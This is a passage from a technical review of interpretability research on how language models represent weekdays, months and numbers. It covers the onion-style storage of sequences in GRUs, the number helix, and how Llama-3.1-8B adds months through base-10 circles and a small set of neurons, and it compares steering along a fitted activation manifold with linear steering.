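The previous section showed that a network's later layers can ignore a clear pattern in its activations. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A pattern that later layers ignore fails the second condition.

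A ring of weekday centroids meets only the information condition. To test the other two, we can move the activation to Friday's place on the ring while the prompt still asks for three days after Monday. If the network uses the ring, it misrepresents the starting day as Friday and should answer "Monday", three days later.

Success would show that the position on the ring is enough to determine the answer from that point on. It wouldn't show whether the starting day affects the answer only through the ring, or how the network adds the three.

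### What fitting to natural activations excludes

Wurgaft and colleagues say only that fitting manifolds to natural activations "helps rule out degenerate solutions", and they don't specify which ones. The analysis and invented examples here are not from their paper.

The theorem holds even when interventions use only values that real inputs produce, so naturalness alone is a weak restriction. It is more useful to require that the shape be simple and that the experimenter fit it without looking at the outcome of any intervention. These restrictions exclude maps that send neighbouring activations to unrelated values just to make the hypothesis pass. DAS adjusts its subspace until the swaps work, whereas a spline is fitted only to the average activations. If moving along the spline produces the predicted answers, that success didn't result from fitting the spline to the intervention outcomes.

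At least three kinds of misleading map remain possible. One puts values in the wrong order. For example, a smooth loop can pass through the seven weekday centroids in any order, and every such loop gives the same interventions at the centroids. Distinguishing the loops requires testing points between the centroids or values left out of the fit.

Another kind of map computes the variable itself. For example, a network might hold the digits x and y in two separate neurons of one layer and add them in a later layer. If we hypothesise that the earlier layer already represents the sum and average its activations for each sum s, the centroid is (s/2, s/2), and all 19 centroids lie on a straight line. Replacing the activation with the centroid for 9, (4.5, 4.5), makes the later layer produce 9. Every such intervention succeeds, although the network has not yet added the digits. The only sign of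 the problem is how widely the activations scatter around the centroids. The inputs (0, 9) and (9, 0) share the centroid for 9 but lie 12.7 apart, whereas neighbouring centroids are 0.7 apart.

The remaining kind combines natural parts in unnatural ways. Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a position on a ring and, in other directions, whether that day falls on a weekend. Moving only the ring position from Friday to Saturday leaves the other part at "not a weekend", a combination that no input produces.

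Fitting to natural activations excludes some but not all degenerate maps, so the third premise holds only with extra checks on held-out values, scatter and the activation as a whole.

### The weekday and month circles

Three studies from 2024 and early 2025 combined geometry with interventions before Wurgaft and colleagues made their proposal. In the earliest, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also has rings for weekdays and months, so a model that has a ring can't necessarily calculate with it.

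The researchers intervened at the token that names the starting day or month. A circular probe gave them a plane in which the days lie roughly on a unit circle. They then replaced the activation with

h = h̄ + V(c − c̄)

where h̄ is the average activation over all prompts, c̄ is that average's position in the plane, c is the ideal position of the target day on the circle, and V turns a shift in the plane back into a shift of the full activation. The intervention used only the target day's label, not an activation from another run. It also removed everything else that distinguished one prompt from another at that token.

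In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole activation. It usually worked better than patching the first five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final position.

The researchers also tried 2,100 positions on and off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, combining 21 distances from the centre with 100 angles. The results suggest that the angle encodes the day. If so, the exact distance from the centre matters less, which weakens the case for staying strictly on the fitted curve.

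The researchers also tested a plane they had found by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder from layer 8. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the target answer, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, a circle fitted in this plane gave a difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary circular probe. When they applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the one from the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, while the ordinary one had almost no effect (0.03). This is some evidence that a shape found without reference to the task can generalise better than one fitted to the task's own prompts.

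The study showed that the position on the circle is enough for the models to identify the starting day, but not how they add the offset, which turned out to be harder to determine.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

The clearest case of a linear method failing is in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. At the end of the input, the hidden vector has to hold all the information about the sequence. The researchers tested three hypotheses about how it stores that information.

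They first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which dimensions belong to which position. An intervention succeeded if swapping the subspaces for some positions changed exactly those tokens in the output. When these interventions failed on the smaller networks, they tried subspaces that each hold a pair of neighbouring tokens.

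That failed too for the smallest networks, so the researchers inspected the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden vector. In a small network, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. This suggested that the network writes all tokens into the same space, each at a different scale, which the researchers call an "onion" representation.

Decimal digits work in a similar way. The number 3.75 stores 3, 7 and 5 on one line at three scales. To change the 7 to a 2, we add 0.1 × (2 − 7) = −0.5 and get 3.25. No direction holds only the middle digit, because there is just one direction. The onion intervention has the same form. To replace token A with token B at position j, it adds

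s(j) · (e_B − e_A)

where e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the tokens and s(j) is a learned scale for the position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention worked, averaged over five training runs.

| Size of hidden vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
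| Subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, the linear interventions almost never worked, but the onion intervention usually did. The search doesn't seem to have caused the linear failures, since DAS succeeded on equally small control networks that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have concluded that the small networks don't store the tokens as separate variables.

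In the largest networks, by contrast, both the onion intervention and the linear ones succeed, so a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique geometry. The gates help identify the geometry because in a network of size 1,024 they close sharply at different times for different dimensions, which gives each position its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues also trained the onion intervention to produce the right outputs instead of fitting a shape to natural activations. Their study is therefore stronger evidence for the importance of the right geometry than for any particular way of finding it.

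### The number helix

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark used a fitted shape more directly in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Their hypothesis was that the activation for a number a lies on a generalised helix,

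h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a matrix C fitted by linear regression. With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle while moving along a line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted point for the right number. They then measured how much the right answer's score rose, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. The table gives the largest rise in any layer for addition and for the three tasks on which the helix did worse than principal components.

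| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solving x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real activation's effect, while the polynomial with as many terms recovered 37%. The other rows suggest that number activations contain structure the helix doesn't capture.

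Two controls address the worry about flexible maps. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat principal components when the researchers patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. The geometry alone left it unclear whether period 2 mattered, because its spike in the Fourier transform appeared with 360 numbers and vanished with 361. The patching interventions showed that the period was useful.

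At the final position, activations closely fit a helix for the answer, a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use a "Clock" algorithm, which rotates one number's position by the other's. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring the two helices to the final position, MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Over 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, which fits a code that repeats every 10.

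They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which they think probably uses a modified algorithm. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what the models represent than about how they add.

### Intrinsic coordinates as causal variables

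Wurgaft and colleagues turn this practice into a general proposal that intrinsic coordinates are the right units for causal analysis. An intrinsic coordinate gives a point's position on a manifold, much as a kilometre marker gives a car's position on a winding road. If the function s maps a coordinate u to a point on the fitted manifold, setting the causal variable to a new value u′ means replacing the activation with s(u′).

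The proposal changes what counts as a variable. DAS describes the starting day by two numbers that give its position in a plane, and it allows any pair of values. The intrinsic coordinate is a single angle, so changing it can't move the representation to the centre of the ring. Similarly, the number helix occupies a nine-dimensional subspace but has one intrinsic coordinate, the number a. The onion networks fit the proposal less well, because one hidden vector holds several discrete tokens at different scales.

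The geometry doesn't fully determine the coordinates. One can describe a point on a flat grid by its row and column or by its positions along the two diagonals, and both descriptions cover the surface equally well. Which pair a network uses as separate variables is a causal question, so answering it requires a causal model even when the surface is clear. A later section covers a task in which Wurgaft and colleagues report separate control of rows and columns.

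Their evidence doesn't yet support the full proposal. A unit of causal analysis should also work for intermediate variables such as the starting day, which the network has to combine with something else before it can answer. But all their experiments change the output directly, and they list manipulating intermediate variables as future work.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire's introduction to its research on geometry, compares geometric structures in a network to data structures in a program, such as stacks and lookup tables, and computation to the operators that read and change them. The essay argues that trying to understand computation without representation is like trying to work out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are.

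The comparison also shows why geometry isn't enough. The same row of memory cells can serve as a stack, where the last item in is the first out, or as a queue, where the first item in is the first out. To tell which it is, one has to see which operations the program performs on the cells, not just how they are arranged.

### The combined procedure

The following steps combine these studies' methods with the checks described above, though no study followed every step. Each step could produce a result that would count against the hypothesis.

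1. Propose a causal model. For the weekday question, one candidate is ordinary addition with a correction for totals above 7. Another moves round a circle and never forms such a total. If the network can't do the task, neither model explains a skill. If the two candidates predict the same result for every planned intervention, the experiment can't favour either.

2. Locate the variables, using patching or DAS. The hypothesis is in trouble if no location gives an interchange intervention accuracy clearly above chance, or if the same search does as well on a network with random weights. It also needs changing if the location turns out to hold a variable's ingredients and not the variable itself.

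3. Describe the geometry at that location. Fit a shape to some of the values and predict where the others will lie. The shape is wrong if held-out values fall far from their predicted places, or if a scrambled order fits as well. Large scatter around the centroids suggests that the network hasn't reduced its inputs to this one variable. A wrong shape needn't mean a wrong causal model, because the network may hold the variable in a different form.

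4. Intervene along the shape and compare the outputs with the causal model's predictions. If nothing changes, the network probably doesn't use the shape there, although a backup route could also hide the effect. If other variables change as well, the coordinate doesn't isolate the one in the hypothesis. If a straight line or a few principal components work equally well, the causal model may be right but the curve adds nothing.

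5. Check that the resulting states stay natural. This should cover the whole activation, the layers after it and the output probabilities. If the altered states lie much further from natural activations than natural activations lie from one another, the right answer may have come from a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Centroids need this check too, since an average of natural activations can fall in a gap between them.

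6. Revise the causal model where its predictions fail, then repeat the test on new inputs and new phrasings. If each revision explains only the failures that prompted it, the researcher is describing the sample and not the network's algorithm.

The causal model of how Llama-3.1-8B does arithmetic with months needed revising. Feucht and colleagues found that the network uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months as for ordinary numbers, even though the months form a ring at the input, which suggests adding by moving around a circle of twelve.

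## How Llama-3.1-8B adds months

There are two simple ways to answer "What month is six months after August?" One is to place the months 30 degrees apart on a circle and rotate. If January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240, and adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420. That is the same position as 60 degrees, which is February. The other way is to number the months, add 8 and 6 to get 14, and subtract 12 to get 2, which is February.

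Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B forms the ordinary sum, 14, at layer 18 and turns it into February in later layers. They tested and rejected the hypothesis that the model adds months by rotation. Rotation was the natural guess because language models represent the months as a circle, and small transformers trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number) compute with circles.

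The two procedures are hard to tell apart because they give the same answer to every question and predict the same output when an experimenter swaps in a different starting month or offset. They differ only in the middle of the computation. A network that adds must represent the sum 14, while a network that rotates represents only a position on the circle of months, where 14 and 2 are the same place.

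Feucht and colleagues' final causal model has one variable for the starting month's number (8), one for the offset (6), one for their sum (14) and one for the length of the cycle (12). The last step subtracts the cycle length from the sum as many times as necessary. The same model covers weekdays with a cycle of 7, clock hours with a cycle of 24 and plain addition with an infinite cycle.

### Where the errors fall

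The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to add every offset from 1 to 24 to every starting month, and did the same for weekdays (offsets up to 14) and hours (up to 48). For comparison, they gave it 10,000 plain sums of the form "a+b=", and it answered 97% of them correctly.

| Task | Offsets within one cycle | All offsets | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum goes past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
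| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

Llama-3.1-8B adds months less accurately as the sum grows. Its accuracy is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 12 to 24, and 31% for sums from 24 to 36. A network that rotates around a circle should be equally accurate on "four months after January" and "four months after November", because both are the same rotation and no month on a circle comes first. In Llama-3.1-8B, January apparently has a special status as the start of the sequence.

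This is only a hint, because the difficulty seems to depend on how the model is tested. Of the 144 month questions with offsets up to 12, 78 go past December. Llama 3 8B, the previous version, missed only one of the 144 when Engels and colleagues tested it, so it got at least 77 of those 78 right. Llama-3.1-8B got about 52 right in the later study. Engels and colleagues used a different prompt and compared only the scores of valid answers, which may account for much of the gap.

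Llama-3.1-8B was also poor at explicit modular arithmetic, such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", even when the sums were no larger than in the calendar questions. It can get from 14 to February in a calendar question, but it can't reliably apply the same step when the problem is written as mathematics.

### Finding the layer where the inputs combine

Feucht and colleagues first patched whole activations to find where the calculation happens. In the weekday task, they took the activation at the final position in layer 15 from "two days after Monday" and put it into "five days after Thursday". In 81% of these swaps, the model combined the new offset with the original starting day, which gives Saturday in this example. The offset therefore reaches the final position by about layer 15. Patching the starting day at its own token stopped having an effect after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that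 attention copies it to the final position shortly before the answer appears there at layer 18.

Patching whole activations couldn't isolate the starting day at the final position, because the offset is already there when the starting day arrives, so the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS). They trained it separately for each task and variable on 3,584 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, and tested it on another 512.

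Suppose the original prompt asks for six months after August and the source prompt asks for three months after January. If the subspace holds the starting month, swapping it should make the model answer July, six months after January. Swapping the offset should give November, three months after August, and swapping the answer should give April. The table shows how often these swaps worked in layer 18, immediately before and after its MLP.

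| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The paper summarises the input results for the three calendar and clock tasks as above 95%, though two of the six figures are slightly lower. After the MLP, accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points. An experimenter can no longer swap August for January while keeping the "six", presumably because the MLP has combined the month and the number.

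In plain addition, even the best subspaces separate the two inputs only about 60% of the time, so the similarity between addition and the other tasks is clearer for the answer than for the inputs. Still, the subspaces that DAS found for different tasks overlapped far more than random subspaces would, most strongly around these layers, although the training did not encourage overlap.

These results show where the calculation happens, but not what kind of calculation it is. If the researchers copy the contents of the answer subspace from "six months after August" into another month question, the model should answer "February" whether the subspace holds the number 14, the number 2 or an angle of 60 degrees. DAS alone therefore could not have ruled out the rotation hypothesis.

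The visible geometry, however, suggested rotation, because the months form a clear ring at the token that names the starting month. But the researchers' probes reliably found a ring for the answer only from layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer has formed. The probes searched only the five directions of greatest variance, so they could have missed a fainter ring at layer 18. Their failure to find one reliably there is a reason to doubt rotation, but does not rule it out.

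### Moving a sum from one task to another

A better way to distinguish the two hypotheses is to move the layer 18 activation into an addition prompt. The model should print "14" if the activation holds 14, but if it holds only a position on the circle of twelve, there is no reason to expect "14" rather than "2".

To test this, Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for months and addition into one subspace with at most 24 dimensions, out of the activation's 4,096. They then ran the model on a month question, copied the part of the layer-18 activation in this subspace into a run on a prompt such as "3+5=", and let the model complete the prompt.

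In over 60% of cases, the patched model printed the sum from the month question, or that sum plus 100. It printed different numbers for "two months after January" and "two months after January plus a year", whose sums are 3 and 15, even though the answer to both is March. The swap never made the model print the name of a month. The subspace at this layer therefore seems to contain the sum but not yet the answer.

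The test also gives a likely reason for many of the model's mistakes. "Twenty months after October" has a sum of 30 (20 + 10), and the right answer is June. Even when the model got such questions wrong, patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. This fits the pattern of errors, since only sums above 12 need converting.

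However, a network might form the sum as a by-product and find the month another way. The researchers therefore also patched in the opposite direction, putting the activation from "6+8=" into an arbitrary month question and expecting "February". For months, this worked about as often as the unmodified model correctly answers month questions with the same sums. Across months, weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40% of the time at layer 18. Later layers can evidently take a number from an ordinary addition problem and turn it into a month.

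The two directions together are the strongest evidence for the addition hypothesis, but this evidence is partial. The swap fails in a third or more of cases, so other information, either outside the chosen subspace or in other layers, may also affect the answer.

The weekday results are even weaker, because it isn't clear which number stands for which day. For months, the obvious numbering works, with January as 1. For weekdays, sums came out 4 too high, so the researchers had to count Monday as 5. In a later experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They chose both numberings after looking at the results, and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The numbering may be unclear because people have no standard one for weekdays, so the training text wouldn't contain one either.

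These findings narrow the apparent disagreement with Engels and colleagues. Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the starting day or month, but the addition happens at the final position. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that stores August on a ring, treats it as 8 for the addition, and later represents February on a ring again.

### Fourteen on several circles

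The model represents 14 using circles other than the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues applied their Fourier probes for plain addition, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, to month, weekday and hour questions at layer 18. The activations for these questions also formed circles.

The table gives the angles for the running example on three of these circles, and adds a circle of twelve for comparison.

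| Period | August (8) | Six (6) | Sum (14) | February (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 12 | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° |

On every circle, the angle for 14 is the sum of the angles for 8 and 6, minus any full turns. The model can therefore add on each circle separately and do all the additions at once. On the circle of twelve, the sum already gives February. On the circles of 5 and 10, 14 and 2 have different positions, so a further step has to convert 14 to 2.

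"Base 10" here refers to the periods, which all divide 100. It doesn't mean the model adds the units, carries a one and then adds the tens. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the team's account for general readers, compares the scheme to a residue number system, which stores a number as its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

The periods also help explain the results that were 100 too high. Because 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, the numbers 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles, so the hundreds digit has to come from something else. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it answers a calendar question, so the patched activation doesn't specify the hundreds digit, and that the model sometimes fills in a 1 when given the addition prompt. If the sum were represented on a circle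 with period 12, we would expect the model to confuse 14 with 2 and 26 instead.

The small circles separate a number sharply from its neighbours. The circle of 100 has a separate place for every number up to 100, but 13, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise is enough to mix them up. On the circle of 2, they are at 180, 0 and 180 degrees. The small circles can't identify a number by themselves, because different numbers can share a position, as 13 and 15 do here.

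*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had already reported similar codes for ordinary numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a separate circle for each decimal digit. Moving a digit halfway round its circle to add 5 often changed the number accordingly. Goodfire says that the team wouldn't have discovered the addition mechanism without already knowing about such features. The DAS results alone would have provided eight- or sixteen-dimensional subspaces with no obvious way to interpret them.

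### Steering the sum

Feucht and colleagues then tested the circles by intervening on them. In the earlier example, "six months after August", changing the target sum from 14 to 6 should make the model answer "June". This requires moving the activation from 144 to 216 degrees on the circle of 10 and from 288 to 72 degrees on the circle of 5, while leaving it at 0 degrees on the circle of 2.

For each circle, the researchers measured the activation's current distance r from the centre and then set its two coordinates to

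(αr cos(2πn′/T), αr sin(2πn′/T))

where n′ is the target sum and α is a scaling factor. For months, they did this on the circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, which overlap most with the subspace that DAS had found for the answer. They then repeated the procedure for every prompt and every target from 1 to 12.

On average, the probability moved to the intended month. Since the researchers fitted the probes only to plain addition, this is good evidence that the model uses the same code for month questions as for sums. It doesn't by itself show that the model forms 14 before converting it, because all the targets were numbers that already stand for a month. That conclusion still depends on the cross-task patching.

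The researchers set α to 10, which puts the activation ten times further from the centre of each circle than in the normal run. Even with this strong intervention, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The researchers infer that the circles at layer 18 may not fully override the rest of the computation. A footnote to Goodfire's post calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason.

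Yudin (2026) independently repeated the experiment on the same model in *Algorithms in a real LLM*. The write-up, published on a personal website, is less careful than a journal paper but includes success rates that the original lacks. With α set to 10, the model gave the target answer 60% of the time for addition, 55% for weekdays and 65% for months.

Success for months was 79% with α at 5, compared with 66% at 10 in the same experiment, and was close to chance at 20. Even a factor of 5 is well outside the normal range. Steering at all five layers from 18 to 22 at once, with α at 10 in each, reduced success for months from about 60% to zero. The activations had probably moved too far from natural ones for the later layers to process.

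### Twenty-eight neurons

The remaining question is how the MLP in layer 18 produces the new angles. Feucht and colleagues took the fixed vector d that each neuron writes to the residual stream and measured how much of it lies in the answer subspace R from DAS:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

The score is 1 if the neuron writes entirely into the subspace and 0 if it writes entirely outside it. A random vector would score about 0.06 for a subspace of 16 dimensions out of 4,096. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and only 28 neurons scored above it for addition. For months, 16 neurons passed the threshold, and for weekdays 15, all of them among the same 28. For hours, 26 neurons passed, and 25 of them were among the 28.

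The researchers then ran the model with only these 28 neurons active in the layer-18 MLP, and again with only these 28 set to zero. The table gives the model's accuracy. The first three tasks used offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
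| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Removing 28 neurons (0.2% of the MLP) by setting them to zero lowered accuracy far more than removing all the others in the layer. Reversing the sign of their activity lowered it further, to 15% on months. But accuracy on every task stayed well above chance when the 28 neurons were zeroed, so the model must have other ways of getting some answers right.

Zeroing the neurons also reduced accuracy on rephrased questions. On a version about the month of someone's birthday, accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. On a version about a pregnancy, it fell from 19% to 13%, but the starting accuracy was so low that this drop is little evidence either way.

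The neurons fall into groups by period. Some are active for every second sum, others for every fifth or tenth, with periods up to 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period as its activity. For example, a neuron that is active for every fifth sum moves the activation on the circle with period 5. For any one question, several neurons in a group are active to different degrees, and their contributions add up to a vector that points to the correct angle.

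Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, which gives it a way to combine the two inputs. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, for the calendar and clock tasks, one sum depends mainly on the starting value and the other mainly on the offset. In one of these neurons, the first sum responds to hours divisible by 5 and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Both respond to "six hours after 15:00", and the total, 15 + 6 = 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

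Such neurons could plausibly supply the products of a and b terms that the "Clock" account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* requires but does not explain. In plain addition, though, none of the 28 neurons separates the inputs this way, so the details must differ between tasks.

Two of the neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off just these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from February to January and March for a sum of 14. One would expect this kind of error if the smallest circle separates adjacent numbers.

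The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. With only these neurons active, most of the extra mistakes in plain addition occurred when both numbers were large, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. Any missing neurons matter less for months, where the sums never went above 36.

### Other routes and other models

Yudin also removed the circles instead of the neurons, by deleting the twelve probe directions (a sine and a cosine for each of six periods) from the layer-18 activation. Accuracy fell only from 66% to 62% for months and from 92% to 86% for addition. Yudin then trained new probes on what was left and found more usable circles, and removing them all took about 36 dimensions. If these numbers are right, the circles that Feucht and colleagues identified are one of several copies of the sum.

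The numbers need checking, however. Deleting twelve probe directions at layer 18 lowered weekday accuracy only to 67% in the first experiment, but from 69% to about 25% in a second experiment in the same write-up. The write-up doesn't explain the difference. It also gives the unmodified model's accuracy on months as 66%, 72% and 83% in different places.

Other evidence suggests that these particular circles don't fully explain how the model adds months. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original study, reports that copying cleaner input circles from a fine-tuned model into the original model barely improved its answers. A later section discusses this result.

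Nobody outside the original group seems to have repeated the cross-task patching or the neuron experiments, and all the evidence for adding months in this way comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers have also found the base-10 number code in GPT-J, Pythia and Mistral, but having the code doesn't mean that a model uses it for the calendar. In a preliminary look at Qwen-2.5-7B, Yudin found strong probes only for periods of 2 and 100.

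Feucht and colleagues did not study how the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B turn 14 into February, the step where the model most often goes wrong. They also tested only questions that count forwards. "Two months before January" would be a useful test, because subtracting 2 from 1 gives −1, which has the same position as 99 on all six circles.

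## Steering along a fitted manifold

By layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, the months lie on a ring again, ten layers after the model formed the sum 14. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along late rings like this one and recorded how the output probabilities changed. They compared this with linear steering, which moves an activation in a straight line towards a target. They conclude that good steering depends on finding the right geometry rather than the right direction.

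Steering follows the activation manifold, the spline through the average activation for each answer. Judging whether steered outputs look natural required a similar description of the model's ordinary outputs.

### A curve of output probabilities

For each weekday question, the researchers took the model's next-token probabilities, summed those for the different spellings of each day, and grouped all remaining tokens as "other". This gave a list of eight probabilities per question. They averaged the lists that share a correct answer to get seven centroids, then took the square root of every probability.

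The straight-line distance between two such lists, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

For example, suppose one output gives Monday 64% and Tuesday 36%, and another gives Monday 36% and Tuesday 64%. The square roots are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the distance is √0.08 / √2 = 0.2. The largest possible distance is 1, which occurs when no answer has a nonzero probability in both outputs.

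Since the probabilities add up to 1, their square roots form a vector of length 1, so every output is a point on a sphere. The researchers fitted a spline through the seven centroids on this sphere and called the curve the behavior manifold. Squaring the coordinates of any point on the curve turns it back into a list of probabilities.

The square root also magnifies small probabilities. Raising a probability from 0 to 1% moves its coordinate by 0.1, while raising it from 50% to 51% moves it by only 0.007. The ring of outputs depends on these small probabilities, because it appears when the model gives most of the probability left over from the right day to neighbouring days. If the model always gave the right day a probability of 1, every pair of days would be the same distance apart and there would be no ring.

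### Straight and curved paths

Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations for the starting and target values, u₀ and u₁ their coordinates on the activation manifold, and s the function that turns a coordinate into a point on it. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two paths are

linear steering: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

manifold steering: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

The researchers placed 50 points along each path. At each point, they overwrote the activation at the final position and let the remaining layers run. They averaged the outputs over 16 prompts and repeated this for up to 50 pairs of values per task.

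In the idealised week from earlier, the days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154. The arc and the straight line from Monday to Thursday both have their midpoints at 77 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The arc's midpoint is still at distance 1 from the centre, but the line's is at distance cos(77°) = 0.22.

To see what this could do to the output, suppose that each day's score is 10 times the dot product of the activation with that day's point on the circle, and that all other words together have a fixed score of 3. Turning these invented scores into probabilities gives:

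| | Midpoint of the line | Midpoint of the arc |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Wednesday, each | 19% | 50% |
| Monday and Thursday, each | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Other days, combined | 2% | 0% |
| Other words | 52% | 0.1% |

The day scores shrink near the centre, so probability shifts to the other words. Similarly, near the middle of a straight path in Llama-3.1-8B, the total probability of unrelated tokens sometimes exceeded that of any single day. On the curved path, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday.

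Linear steering also produced what Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation", in which probability jumps from Monday to Thursday without passing through the days between. This is probably because the curve through the seven day centroids bends so far out of a plane that the straight path misses Tuesday and Wednesday. Seven centroids can spread over as many as six dimensions. In the table, which assumes a flat circle, Tuesday and Wednesday are still the most likely days at the midpoint of the line.

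The two paths begin and end at the same average activations and differ only in between. Someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday can jump to the endpoint. The curve matters more for reaching an intermediate value, such as an age of 50 on the way from 36 to 91.

### Measuring the match

The researchers measured the match between activations and outputs in three ways. The first is the distance correlation from earlier, which involves no intervention. If aᵢⱼ is the distance between values i and j on the activation manifold, bᵢⱼ is the distance between them on the behavior manifold, and ā and b̄ are the averages, the correlation is

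r = Σ(aᵢⱼ − ā)(bᵢⱼ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢⱼ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢⱼ − b̄)²)

A correlation of 1 means that distances on one curve increase linearly with those on the other. The test's design partly guarantees a high correlation.

Next, they measured how far the steered outputs stray from the behavior manifold, using the Bhattacharyya distance,

D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum measures the overlap between two outputs and equals 1 if they are identical. In the earlier example it is 0.96, so D is 0.04. The "energy" of a path adds up this distance over the 50 points:

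E = Σ D(pₜ, qₜ)

where pₜ is the output at point t and qₜ is the closest point to it on the behavior manifold. The name comes from machine-learning models that assign low energy to likely states.

The last measurement, which the researchers call the pullback, works in the opposite direction. Instead of choosing a path through the activations and observing the outputs, they chose a path along the behavior manifold and searched for activations that would produce it:

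1. Pick 20 evenly spaced outputs on the behavior manifold between two values.
2. Start with a straight line between the two average activations, in the first 32 principal components.
3. Run the model with the activation at each point along the line, and measure the squared Hellinger distance between its output and the target.
4. Adjust ten control points, which define a smooth path, to reduce the total distance. Repeat until it stops improving.

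They then compared the path they had found with the activation manifold. If xₜ is a point on the new path, mₜ is the nearest point on the manifold steering path and x̄ is the average of the xₜ, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ‖xₜ − mₜ‖² / Σ‖xₜ − x̄‖²

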